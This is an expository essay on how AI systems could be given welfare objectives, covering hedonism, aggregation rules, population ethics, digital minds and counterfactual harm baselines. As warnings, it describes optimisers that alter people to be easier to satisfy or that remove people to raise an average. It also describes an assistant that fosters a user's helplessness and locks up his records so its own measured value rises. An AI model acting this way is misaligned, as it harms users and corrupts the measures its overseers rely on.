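In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Inside, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they would refuse. LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism* presents the case as a problem for hedonism, because a person's well-being seems to depend on more than total pleasure.

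If refusing to enter Nozick's experience machine is right for the sake of your own welfare, hedonism is wrong. This objection doesn't depend on faulty measurement, since Nozick stipulates that the machine works, or on a runaway optimiser. The hedonist's best reply is that people refuse for other reasons. They doubt that the machine would work, worry about the family they would leave behind, or are attached to the life they have. Philosophers test for this attachment by reversing the case. Suppose you learn that you have spent your life so far inside the machine, and you may now leave for a real life about which you know nothing. Anyone who hesitates gives weight to something other than contact with reality.

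This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. Many people think that a man whose wife only pretends to love him is worse off than he believes, even if he never finds out, and this example does not involve a choice to plug into a machine. A hedonist could give more weight to pleasure taken in something true, but then experience would no longer be the only thing that mattered.

### Getting used to things

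People adapt to lasting conditions more than they expect. Kahneman and colleagues note that most people are very surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and lottery winners are not particularly happy. This is probably because people imagine the shock of becoming paraplegic and judge the following years by it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, treat such errors as a reason to consider judging policies by experience instead of by preferences.

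Adaptation makes a large difference to the sum. Suppose an injury lowers someone's experience by 3 points at first, and the loss halves every year. The total loss is 3/ln 2, or about 4.3 point-years. Someone who ignored adaptation would predict a loss of 120 point-years over forty years. Suppose also that traffic noise lowers experience by half a point and nobody gets used to it. Over the same forty years, the total loss is 20 point-years. With these invented numbers, a system that maximised U would deal with the noise before it prevented the injury.

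Some of that may be a measurement error. An injured person who reports a 7 may mean what they used to mean by a 5, and the theory requires the scale to stay constant. If the feeling really has recovered, the measurement is sound and people were wrong about how bad the injury would feel. Anyone who still thinks the injury is terrible because the person can no longer walk disagrees with hedonism. This disagreement matters more with a strong optimiser, because teaching people to be content with poverty may be easier than relieving it. The hedonist can answer that poverty also brings cold, pain and worry, to which people may never fully adapt, but that is an empirical claim and could be false in a particular case.

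### Pain worth having

Athletic training hurts, but it still increases the integral if the later pleasure is large enough. If a system told every runner to stay at home, its developers would have implemented the target badly, by counting too short a period or discounting the future too heavily. Hedonists can also define pleasure more broadly. LibreTexts describes the philosopher Fred Feldman's attitudinal hedonism as counting psychological pleasures as well as physical ones, so a runner with burning legs may be enjoying the race.

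Read gives the harder example of Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and got no reward for it. His total experienced welfare might well be lower than that of someone with a pleasant and unremarkable life, and he might have chosen the struggle anyway. A hedonist has to say that van Gogh's life was bad for him, even though his paintings were good for millions of other people. Measuring his welfare better would not change that conclusion. Many would find it quite plausible, though it implies that a system devoted to his welfare should have talked him out of painting.

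People disagree about grief in a similar way. A pill that dulled it might also dull the attachments that give people much of their happiness, and the resulting loss in U would be a reason not to take it. If the pill removed only the grief, a hedonist would have to recommend it. People who would refuse it believe that grief is a fitting response to a death, and the integral does not account for whether a feeling is fitting.

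### What other targets would have a system do

Suppose a man's wife has died. An assistant can imitate her voice every evening, which he would enjoy, or encourage him to go back to his choir, which would be painful for the first months.

If the target is experienced welfare, the assistant will imitate the woman's voice when it predicts that doing so will make the man's years more pleasant overall, even if he half forgets that the voice is not hers. A hedonist may expect old friends to give him more lasting pleasure than an imitation would, but the choice depends entirely on that prediction.

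Evaluated welfare is a person's own judgement of their life. With that as its target, the assistant would choose whatever led him to judge his life more favourably. He might rate a life with the choir higher because he was proud of having coped, even though his evenings were less pleasant. This target respects his view of what matters, but it also lets errors of memory affect the result. In a colonoscopy trial, researchers left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for half of the 682 patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many less painful than what came before, and patients in that group gave the procedure better ratings. A system that maximised their ratings would prolong every examination, whereas one that maximised U during the examination would end it promptly. Over a whole life, U could still favour the extra minute if milder memories made people willing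 to return for a test that caught a cancer.

Flourishing accounts count friendship, activity and an accurate view of one's situation as parts of a good life. On these accounts, the choir is the better option for the man, and on some versions it would be even if he never enjoyed singing again. They also clearly rule out electrodes and the experience machine. However, they allow someone else's idea of a good life to override the man's own feelings, and a developer who writes that idea down is again choosing a list of goods.

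A hybrid theory could count pleasure only if the person knows how it comes about and endorses having it that way. The assistant would have to tell the widower plainly what the voice was and find out whether he wanted that kind of comfort. The evenings would count in full if he did, and for nothing if he would be ashamed of them. This fits many people's reactions to all the cases above, but it has trouble explaining why colic is bad for a baby, who cannot endorse anything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* explores a different hybrid, which gives the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain more weight than the parts that override them, so the colic would count whether or not anyone endorsed it.

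Hedonists can also reply that changing the target does not solve the problem of the electrodes. Hibbard changed his target from expressions of happiness to long-term life satisfaction, but in 2012 he found that his machine would still alter people to make them easier to satisfy. A system with that much power over people could produce endorsement as easily as pleasure. Perverse instantiation is therefore weak evidence for preferring evaluated welfare or a hybrid to experienced welfare. The experience machine and the grief pill are better evidence, because they count against hedonism even when the system has modest power and the measurements are accurate.

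## Whose welfare counts and how it is added up

If an AI system affects only one person, its developers just need a measure of that person's welfare. Most systems affect many people, and what helps one person often leaves another worse off. The formula for J in the opening section uses a weighted sum, but developers could combine the individual welfare measures in other ways.

### Four rules for two people

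Suppose a system has to choose between two options that affect Ann and Ben. Option P gives Ann a welfare of 9 and Ben 3. Option Q gives Ann 6 and Ben 5. Economists call a rule that scores such outcomes for a whole group a social welfare function. Four are common:

- The sum adds everyone's welfare. P wins by 12 to 11.
- Maximin looks only at the worst-off person. Q wins by 5 to 3.
- A prioritarian rule also adds, but first transforms the figures so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If the transformation is the square root, P wins narrowly, by 4.73 to 4.69.
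- The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the figures. Q wins by 30 to 27.

These rules are closely related. Ranking options by the product of people's welfare levels is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so the Nash product is a prioritarian rule with a more curved transformation than the square root. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe a family of rules that add up −e^(−γu) across people, where u is each person's welfare. As γ approaches zero the ranking approaches that of the sum, and as γ grows it approaches maximin. In this example, P still wins at γ = 0.1 but Q wins at γ = 0.2, and a developer cannot determine from the welfare figures which γ to use.

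### Which comparisons each rule needs

All four rules treat Ann's and Ben's numbers as comparable in some way. The table shows what happens if Ben's scale differs from Ann's, either because his units are twice as large or because his zero is in a different place.

| Rule | Original figures | Ben's figures doubled | 3 added to Ben's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | P, 12 to 11 | Q, 16 to 15 | P, 15 to 14 |
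| Maximin | Q, 5 to 3 | tie at 6 | tie at 6 |
| Sum of square roots | P, 4.73 to 4.69 | Q, 5.61 to 5.45 | P, 5.45 to 5.28 |
| Nash product | Q, 30 to 27 | Q, 60 to 54 | P, 54 to 48 |

The sum needs a common unit, because it weighs Ann's loss of 3 against Ben's gain of 2, but it does not need a common zero as long as the same people exist under both options. Maximin requires comparing people's welfare levels to identify who is worse off. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and would choose Q in the third column and P in the fourth. The square-root rule needs both a common unit and a meaningful zero. The Nash product needs no common unit, since doubling Ben's figures doubles the score of both options, but it needs the right zero for each person. It also stops working when welfare is negative, because two people at −5 would get a score of 25,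 the same as two people at 5.

Blackorby and Bossert report a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem showing that, under fairly weak conditions, a developer cannot avoid all such comparisons. The two-person case has a short proof. Suppose that stretching or shifting either person's scale never affects the ranking. We can then rescale Ann's figures so that P becomes (5, 3) and Q becomes (3, 5). An impartial rule must rank these equally, so it must also rank the original P and Q equally. A third option, R, gives Ann 8 and Ben 2. By the same argument, R is as good as Q, and therefore as good as P, even though both people are better off under P.

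One way round the theorem is to rescale each person's figures so that their worst available option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then add. If P and Q are the only options, they tie. If we add an option that gives Ann 0 and Ben 4, which is worse than Q for both of them, Q beats P by 1.67 to 1, so the result depends on an option nobody would choose. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that the old claim that aggregation requires interpersonal comparisons is false on a narrow reading, but defends a revised version.

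Developers who train a model on average user ratings have already chosen to add up welfare across users, and they assume that one point means the same amount of welfare for each user. That assumption needs checking because people use survey scales differently.

### The user or everyone affected

An objective can be defined by welfare and still count only one person. If an assistant helps a tenant outbid another family for a flat, the tenant's welfare rises, but an objective that counts only the tenant leaves out the family's loss.

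Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If Mark didn't want this, direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on regardless, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed. Better engineering could help in the first case, but the second failure comes from Mark's decision to carry on.

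Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which people generally agree, such as that saving lives is good. Such a system may still harm some people. For example, a firm whose AI wins customers from a rival harms the rival, but most societies accept this if consumers benefit. Korinek and Balwit also do not expect society to rank every option. Their definition is easier to defend than a complete social welfare function, but it leaves many choices open, especially in larger groups, where agreement is rarer.

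"Everyone affected" also needs a definition. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of who counts "standing". He writes about AI that follows the combined ethical views of society, but the same question applies to a welfare objective. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, people who breathe its exhaust have no say. Baum cites a finding by Mersky and Samaras that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how such cars were programmed, which would add up to a large amount of energy across a global fleet.

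Children, about a quarter of the world's population, usually have parents to look after their interests. Future generations are less protected, because people tend to care less about the distant future and an AI that learned from them would probably do the same. Animals cannot vote or rate an AI's answers, but if welfare depends on experience, any animal that can suffer has welfare. Baum argues that designers cannot leave the AI to decide whose views count, since any procedure it uses must already count some views and not others, as when men in the United States voted to give women the vote.

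### Adding new people

Once future people count, a system's choices can change how many people there are. Total and average welfare can then rank options differently, even though they rank them identically for a fixed population.

A population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 8 each has a total welfare of 8,000. A population of 100,000 people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, has a total of 10,000. Maximising total welfare therefore means choosing the second population, a result Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The ranking depends heavily on where zero is set. If a neutral life were at 0.5 on this scale, the larger population's total, measured from that point, would be −40,000.

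An objective that maximises average welfare avoids this but has a worse problem. Adding 1,000 people at 7 to the original population lowers the average from 8 to 7.5, while adding ten people in torment, at −10, lowers it only to about 7.82. This objective therefore ranks creating the ten tortured people above creating the thousand happy ones. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes this as a dramatic case of what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Hibbard warned that a system can also raise an average by removing people who are below it. Combining people's values instead of their welfare carries a similar risk. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to change the society whose values the AI follows.

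It is tempting to look for a cleverer formula, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that none can satisfy several plausible conditions at once. Eckersley gives a simple version of the theorem, which goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the 1,000 people at 8. Raise them to 8.1 and add a very large number of people at 0.1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the world is no worse.
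2. Replace this unequal population with an equally large one in which everyone is at 0.2. If the number added was large enough, greater equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 0.3, which is clearly better.

The vast population at 0.3 must therefore be better than the original 1,000. But most people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of barely tolerable lives. If the original 1,000 are such a population, the two claims contradict each other.

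Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the theorem, because the problem remains whenever the learned model ranks every outcome. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while people disagree about it. He proposes objectives that leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be left open, because if only one were, the others would imply an answer to it. When the system meets an undecided comparison, it could do nothing, ask a human or look for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal. An assistant that gives career advice will seldom face such a choice, but one that allocates medical resources may well face it, since its decisions can affect people's fertility as well as the length and quality of their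 lives.

Another response is to count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. This removes any reason to create new people just to raise the total. Taken strictly, it also removes most of the reason to limit climate change for future generations, because who is born later depends on what we do now.

### The utility monster and digital minds

Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets far more welfare from any resource than anyone else does. If each apple gives you 1 unit of welfare and the monster 100, an AI that maximises total welfare would give the monster every apple.

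The other rules give the monster less. Suppose one human and one monster divide a fixed supply of resources. The human's welfare equals their share, and the monster's is 100 times its share. The monster gets everything under the sum, 99 per cent under the square-root rule, half under the Nash product and 1 per cent under maximin. But maximin has a similar problem with a wretched being whose life improves only slightly however much it receives. Maximin would keep giving that being more as long as it remained the worst-off.

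In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers could one day build "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. If computers can have minds, engineers could copy those minds in moments and run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, giving each one thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. Digital minds might also enjoy stronger pleasures. Pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not need to reproduce that imbalance in a digital mind. On desire theories, which equate welfare with getting what one wants, super-beneficiaries could be even easier to create, because a programmer could give a mind a single, easily satisfied wish, such as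 that a particular red button be pressed at least once.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims, that one digital mind could outweigh a human and that many digital minds could do so collectively. The difference matters when choosing a rule because the Nash product protects people from being outweighed by one mind with intense pleasures, but not by many minds. One human and one digital mind would each get half the resources, however intense the digital mind's pleasures. With 999 digital minds and one human, the human would get a thousandth.

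The difficulty remains even if one rejects utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, the payment falls below what a human needs to live. Restricting their reproduction, or paying humans more, would protect humans but treat beings of equal moral status unequally. Shulman and Bostrom think some restrictions could be fair, since societies would probably limit human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

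### Whether AI systems have welfare

Some philosophers think existing AI systems already raise the question of whether an AI can have welfare. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory, goals and plans written in ordinary text. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, so it invited residents and asked what activities they would like. On many theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways one believes would bring it about. If so, the agent wanted a party, and if welfare is getting what one wants, a successful party was good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that welfare does not require consciousness, though they do not claim to have proved that any AI system has welfare.

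The weak point is the link between desire and consciousness. Some philosophers hold that desiring something partly means being disposed to take pleasure in it. On that view, an agent without feelings has no desires, even if it makes plans.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) list Dorsch, Fanciullo and Seth among the sceptics. They assumed that language models might have welfare and tried to measure it. They let several of Anthropic's models explore a virtual building with four rooms, which contained letters about topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The models' stated preferences correlated with where they chose to go, more strongly for some models than for others. But their answers to a well-being questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning.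 Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare. A model could also have learned from human writing both to say that it dislikes insults and to avoid them.

A developer's theory of welfare affects who counts. An objective based on desires might include today's language agents, while one based on experience would include them only if they are conscious. An objective that counts all experience cannot exclude a conscious program because it runs on silicon. If the objective is to maximise total expected welfare, programs with only a small probability of being conscious can dominate the total when there are enough of them. Suppose each of a million running programs has a 1 per cent chance of having a life as good as an average person's. Their expected welfare equals that of 10,000 people, and making more copies may be the cheapest way to increase it. The same arithmetic gives a strong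 reason not to run programs that might suffer.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a future in which digital minds make the world enormously richer. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the outcome would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible in terms of total welfare. They think ordinary human interests might also be served more than 90 per cent as well as if humans had everything. Maximising total welfare would still mean giving super-beneficiaries the last 0.01 per cent, so humans would need a separate rule to protect their share. That rule would have to last after digital minds outnumbered humans, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design those minds to support it.

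## Value compared with what would have happened otherwise

A rule for adding up welfare ranks outcomes whatever caused them. If a town's exam results improve in the year its schools adopt a tutoring program, the pupils may be better off, but the cause may be a new headteacher. Working out how much the program contributed requires an estimate of W(b), the baseline term in the formula for J, and people often disagree about which alternative b should be.

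### How a causal model answers "what if"

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines counterfactuals with a structural causal model. The model lists the variables in a situation and gives each an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's general constitution. Given the noise and the action, the equations determine the outcome.

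Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: inferring the noise from what actually happened, changing the action while holding the noise fixed, and recomputing the outcome.

In the paper's main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so both treatments have the same survival rate of 80 per cent.

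If a patient dies after treatment 1, the treatment had no effect and the disease was fatal in this patient, so the patient would also have died without treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the treatment killed them. Assuming the treatment's effect is independent of the course of the disease, the death is no evidence of how the disease would have progressed, so the patient had an even chance of surviving untreated.

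### Harm, benefit and harm aversion

On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had it not been performed. Richens and colleagues turn this into a quantity by comparing the action with a default action, which serves as the baseline:

harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

benefit = E[ max(0, U(actual) − U(default)) ]

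U is the person's utility, for which a welfare objective would substitute W. The maximum keeps the two apart, so that one patient's gain cannot hide another's loss. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the treatments compare like this:

| | Survival | Harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

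The last column is the same for both treatments because benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A system that maximises expected utility therefore ranks the treatments equally, but doctors, according to the paper, systematically prefer the first. To capture that preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility, giving V = U − λ × harm, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

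Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would otherwise receive. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and with enough risk aversion it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which leaves Alice $10 better off in every case.

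Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose of zero as the default. The model was fitted to data from randomised trials. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion to 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the dose with the largest average effect, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of that effect. The study did not test these results on patients, and the harm figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's noise term would be the same at every dose.

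Having people mark down treatments like the second one can't make an ordinary reward avoid needless harm in every environment. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make any objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome favour an action that does more harm than an alternative for no extra utility. This happens even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem covers reward models learned from human feedback, since they too score what happened. It doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice.

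### When subtracting a baseline changes the choice

A baseline that no action affects does not change how an expected-value maximiser ranks actions, as the opening section explained. For the same reason, Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, ignore any part of a loss that does not depend on the decision. One way to make the baseline matter again is to weigh losses more heavily than gains, as in the treatment example.

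Comparing results with what would have happened otherwise also matters when an objective counts only the people a system serves. Suppose a tutoring program can take one more pupil. Mia would score 90 without it and 92 with it, while Leo would score 40 without it and 60 with it. The program should take Mia if the school judges it by its own pupils' marks, but Leo if the school subtracts what each pupil would have scored anyway. If the school counted both pupils' marks whether or not they were tutored, it would choose Leo without any subtraction, because the marks would total 150 with Leo in the program and 132 with Mia in it.

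Engineers who train many agents together use a similar subtraction to give each agent credit for its own contribution. Imagine fifty traffic-light controllers that share the goal of shortening journeys across a city. If each one's reward is the result for the whole city, a controller can hardly detect its own effect among those of the other 49. A difference reward solves this by subtracting the result the city would have had if that one controller had followed a fixed timetable:

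Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

Agent i cannot influence the second term, so as long as the other agents' behaviour stays the same, whatever raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The agent's best action is unchanged, but much of the noise cancels. However, the difference rewards need not add up to G. If two alarms detect a fire and either alone would have saved the building, each has a difference reward of zero, so a landlord who removed every alarm with a reward of zero would remove both.

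Koch and Imai describe a subtler case, in which the comparison depends on the decision itself. A judge can release an arrested person, impose supervision or order detention, and may regret a harsh decision if a milder one would also have prevented a crime. In an invented example, 60 per cent of people would commit no crime if released, 70 per cent would commit none under supervision, and nobody would commit one in detention. A crime counts as a loss of 10, supervision as 1 and detention as 3. The expected losses are 4 for release, 4 for supervision and 3 for detention, so the judge orders detention. If the judge also counts a regret of 2 for each milder decision that would have prevented a crime, the losses become 4, 5.2 and 5.6, and the judge releases the person. Koch and Imai prove that with three or more options, losses of this kind can produce rankings that no loss based on the actual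 outcome alone can reproduce. With two options, there is always an equivalent loss based on the actual outcome alone.

A system's own actions can also change the baseline. The system can then raise its score by making the alternative worse, without making anyone better off.

### What a trial cannot reveal

Suppose a trial assigns people at random to use a system or do without it. Of those with the system, 60 per cent do well, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. The net gain is 10 percentage points, apart from sampling error, but at least three very different populations of 100 people fit this result:

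| | Nobody worse off | Outcomes unrelated | Most possible worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Do well only with the system | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Do well only without it | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Do badly either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The third row contains the people the system makes worse off. Their number cannot exceed 40, because only 40 people do badly with the system, and it can be as low as zero. A larger trial would not narrow this range, since each participant would still experience only one of the two conditions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) derive such limits in *Counterfactual Harm* using the classical Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

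The same problem affects the example of the two treatments. Trials of either one would show 80 per cent survival, against 50 per cent without treatment, and these figures are consistent with a rate of harm anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome statistics alone cannot distinguish the safe treatment from the dangerous one, which requires knowledge of how each works in the body.

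For the system in the trial, the harm-penalised gain is 10 − λh, where h is the percentage of people made worse off. At λ = 1, the gain could be anywhere from +10 to −30. A developer whose λ is 0.25 or less can deploy the system without knowing h, but a more harm-averse developer needs to know more about it. Koch and Imai show that when decisions are effectively random given what the researchers recorded about each person, data can settle every comparison between policies only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome, plus a part that no decision affects. The regret in the bail example is additive, but a "do no harm" loss is not, because it treats killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

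Extra assumptions narrow the range:

- If the system never makes anyone worse off, h is zero. Statisticians call this monotonicity. With outcomes that are simply good or bad, it makes every counterfactual loss additive, but it assumes the answer to the question.
- If people who would do well without the system are also more likely to do well with it, h is at most 20. This is plausible when general health or skill helps in both conditions. It is less so for an assistant that helps beginners and distracts experts.
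- Information about the participants can help a lot. Suppose half of them are experts, who do well 80 per cent of the time without the system and 40 per cent with it, while beginners go from 20 to 80 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 60, but h must now be between 20 and 40. If the experts instead went from 90 to 100 per cent and the beginners from 10 to 20, h would be at most 5.

Sawant and Stensrud point out that no data can test the first two assumptions, because each concerns what the same person would experience in two incompatible situations. They expect background information to help less when outcomes have many levels. They prefer to define harm by averages, so that a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility compared with standard care. A trial can measure that, but the definition does not distinguish between the three populations in the table. People who care whether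 a system takes from some to give to others will want to tell these populations apart, at least by checking the effects on groups they can identify.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

One of philosophers' two main objections to the comparative account concerns pre-emption, where an act causes a loss that something else was about to cause. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. The comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which seems wrong.

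Beckers and colleagues respond with a definition that combines a theory of causation with a default utility, a level of welfare that serves as the standard. An action harms someone if the outcome is below the default and taking that action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The causal test can hold some actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

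Their military example shows why this matters for machines. A drone has to choose between bombing a camp of refugees and bombing a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees. Because the rebels would have killed them anyway, the refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, so an objective that used inaction as its baseline would record no loss.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. But the causal model does not determine which routes to count, so someone has to decide that before a machine can calculate the harm. Two of their cases have the same causal structure. In the first, a thief takes $1 from a man, which stops a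 second thief from taking $2. In the second, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues count the direct effect in the first case and the total effect in the second, because the bystander acts in order to prevent the torture.

They also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have fired instead. The causal test can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, and it then implies that the officer harmed the soldier. In another, Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague reimburses him in full. Bob ends up at his default level, so the definition misses the harm of the theft.

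Pre-emption becomes a serious problem when several systems judge their actions by what would have happened otherwise. It can look unimportant in a single system's decision, since the person ends up equally badly off either way. But suppose two lenders' programs each deal with a customer who, if refused a ruinous loan, would accept one from the other lender. Each program's contribution to his ruin is then zero, so neither has a reason to refuse him. The fire-alarm problem has the same structure, but involves a rescue instead of a loss.

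The other objection is that the comparative account confuses harming with failing to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both papers reply that whether this counts as harm depends on the default. Robin had no claim to the clubs. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season, Beckers and colleagues would say that he was harmed by not getting one. They also say that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects them. On this view, a developer who wants to train a system to avoid harm first needs to know what people are entitled to expect.

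### Choosing a baseline and gaming it

The choice can reverse the verdict on a system. Suppose an assistant has planned a man's days for three years, and his welfare is now 5.8 on a ten-point scale. With invented figures, his result looks like this:

| Baseline | Welfare under it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the assistant off today | 4.5 | +1.3 |
| Keeping its previous version | 5.5 | +0.3 |
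| Never having had it | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| What the developer promised him | 6.2 | −0.4 |
| The best alternative, a tool that teaches planning | 6.5 | −0.7 |

The first and third rows both describe inaction, but they differ because the man has forgotten how to plan for himself. If the assistant's value is measured against switching it off today, it gains by encouraging this, since it appears more valuable as he becomes more helpless. It would also gain from keeping his records in a form that no other program could read. Comparing him with people who never had the assistant removes this incentive, provided the developer sets up that group before deployment. The comparison becomes harder to interpret once nearly everyone has an assistant and shops and banks no longer cater for people without one. Developers face a similar choice of baseline when they penalize a system for reducing the goals people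 could attain.

Using the previous policy as the baseline is convenient because records of it usually exist. A developer can game it by releasing a poor version first, or by letting the old version deteriorate before the comparison. Even honest comparisons can go wrong when the baseline advances with each adoption. Sawant and Stensrud construct a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

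- without treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent disease;
- with strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a strain that resists even strong drugs;
- with weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and five-sixths develop a strain that resists weak drugs.

Sawant and Stensrud treat latent disease as better than either resistant strain, and the strain that resists strong drugs as the worse of the two. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. If a hospital adopted each new treatment that helped at least as many patients as it harmed, it would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

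The example depends on counting patients without regard to how much each one gains or loses, and on changing the baseline at every step. If a developer keeps one default throughout, the harm-penalised utility gives each option a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. Citing a companion paper, Koch and Imai report more generally that preferences based on counterfactual losses are consistent when people state them over all the potential outcomes together.

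Comparison with the best available alternative is stricter, since a system can never score above zero, but a developer can weaken it by leaving options off the list. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its owner, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the other car, and hitting the fence was better. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. Their definition does not settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options to include.

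What people are owed is often both the most natural standard for harm and the hardest to measure. Beckers and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall but overlooks one patient's operable tumour. When the patient dies, his family compares what happened with the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that any fair comparison must assume that policy. A company can also game this kind of standard more slowly, by letting its service decline until customers stop expecting better.

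The best baseline depends on its purpose. For training, the safest baseline is one the system cannot influence, such as the outcomes of people randomly assigned to go without it. When deciding whether to offer the system, developers should also compare it with the best alternative they could provide. What people are owed may work better as a minimum for each user than as a baseline to subtract, because giving one user more than they are owed does not excuse giving another less.

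### Errors that only the system would have made

Once a system is in use, people react strongly to mistakes that would not have happened without it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, discuss the self-driving taxis that General Motors' Cruise ran in San Francisco. A report in September 2023 found that they caused 94 per cent fewer accidents than human drivers in a similar service. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. Lehner and Yeo think a human driver would not have made that mistake. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and GM took the taxis off the road everywhere.

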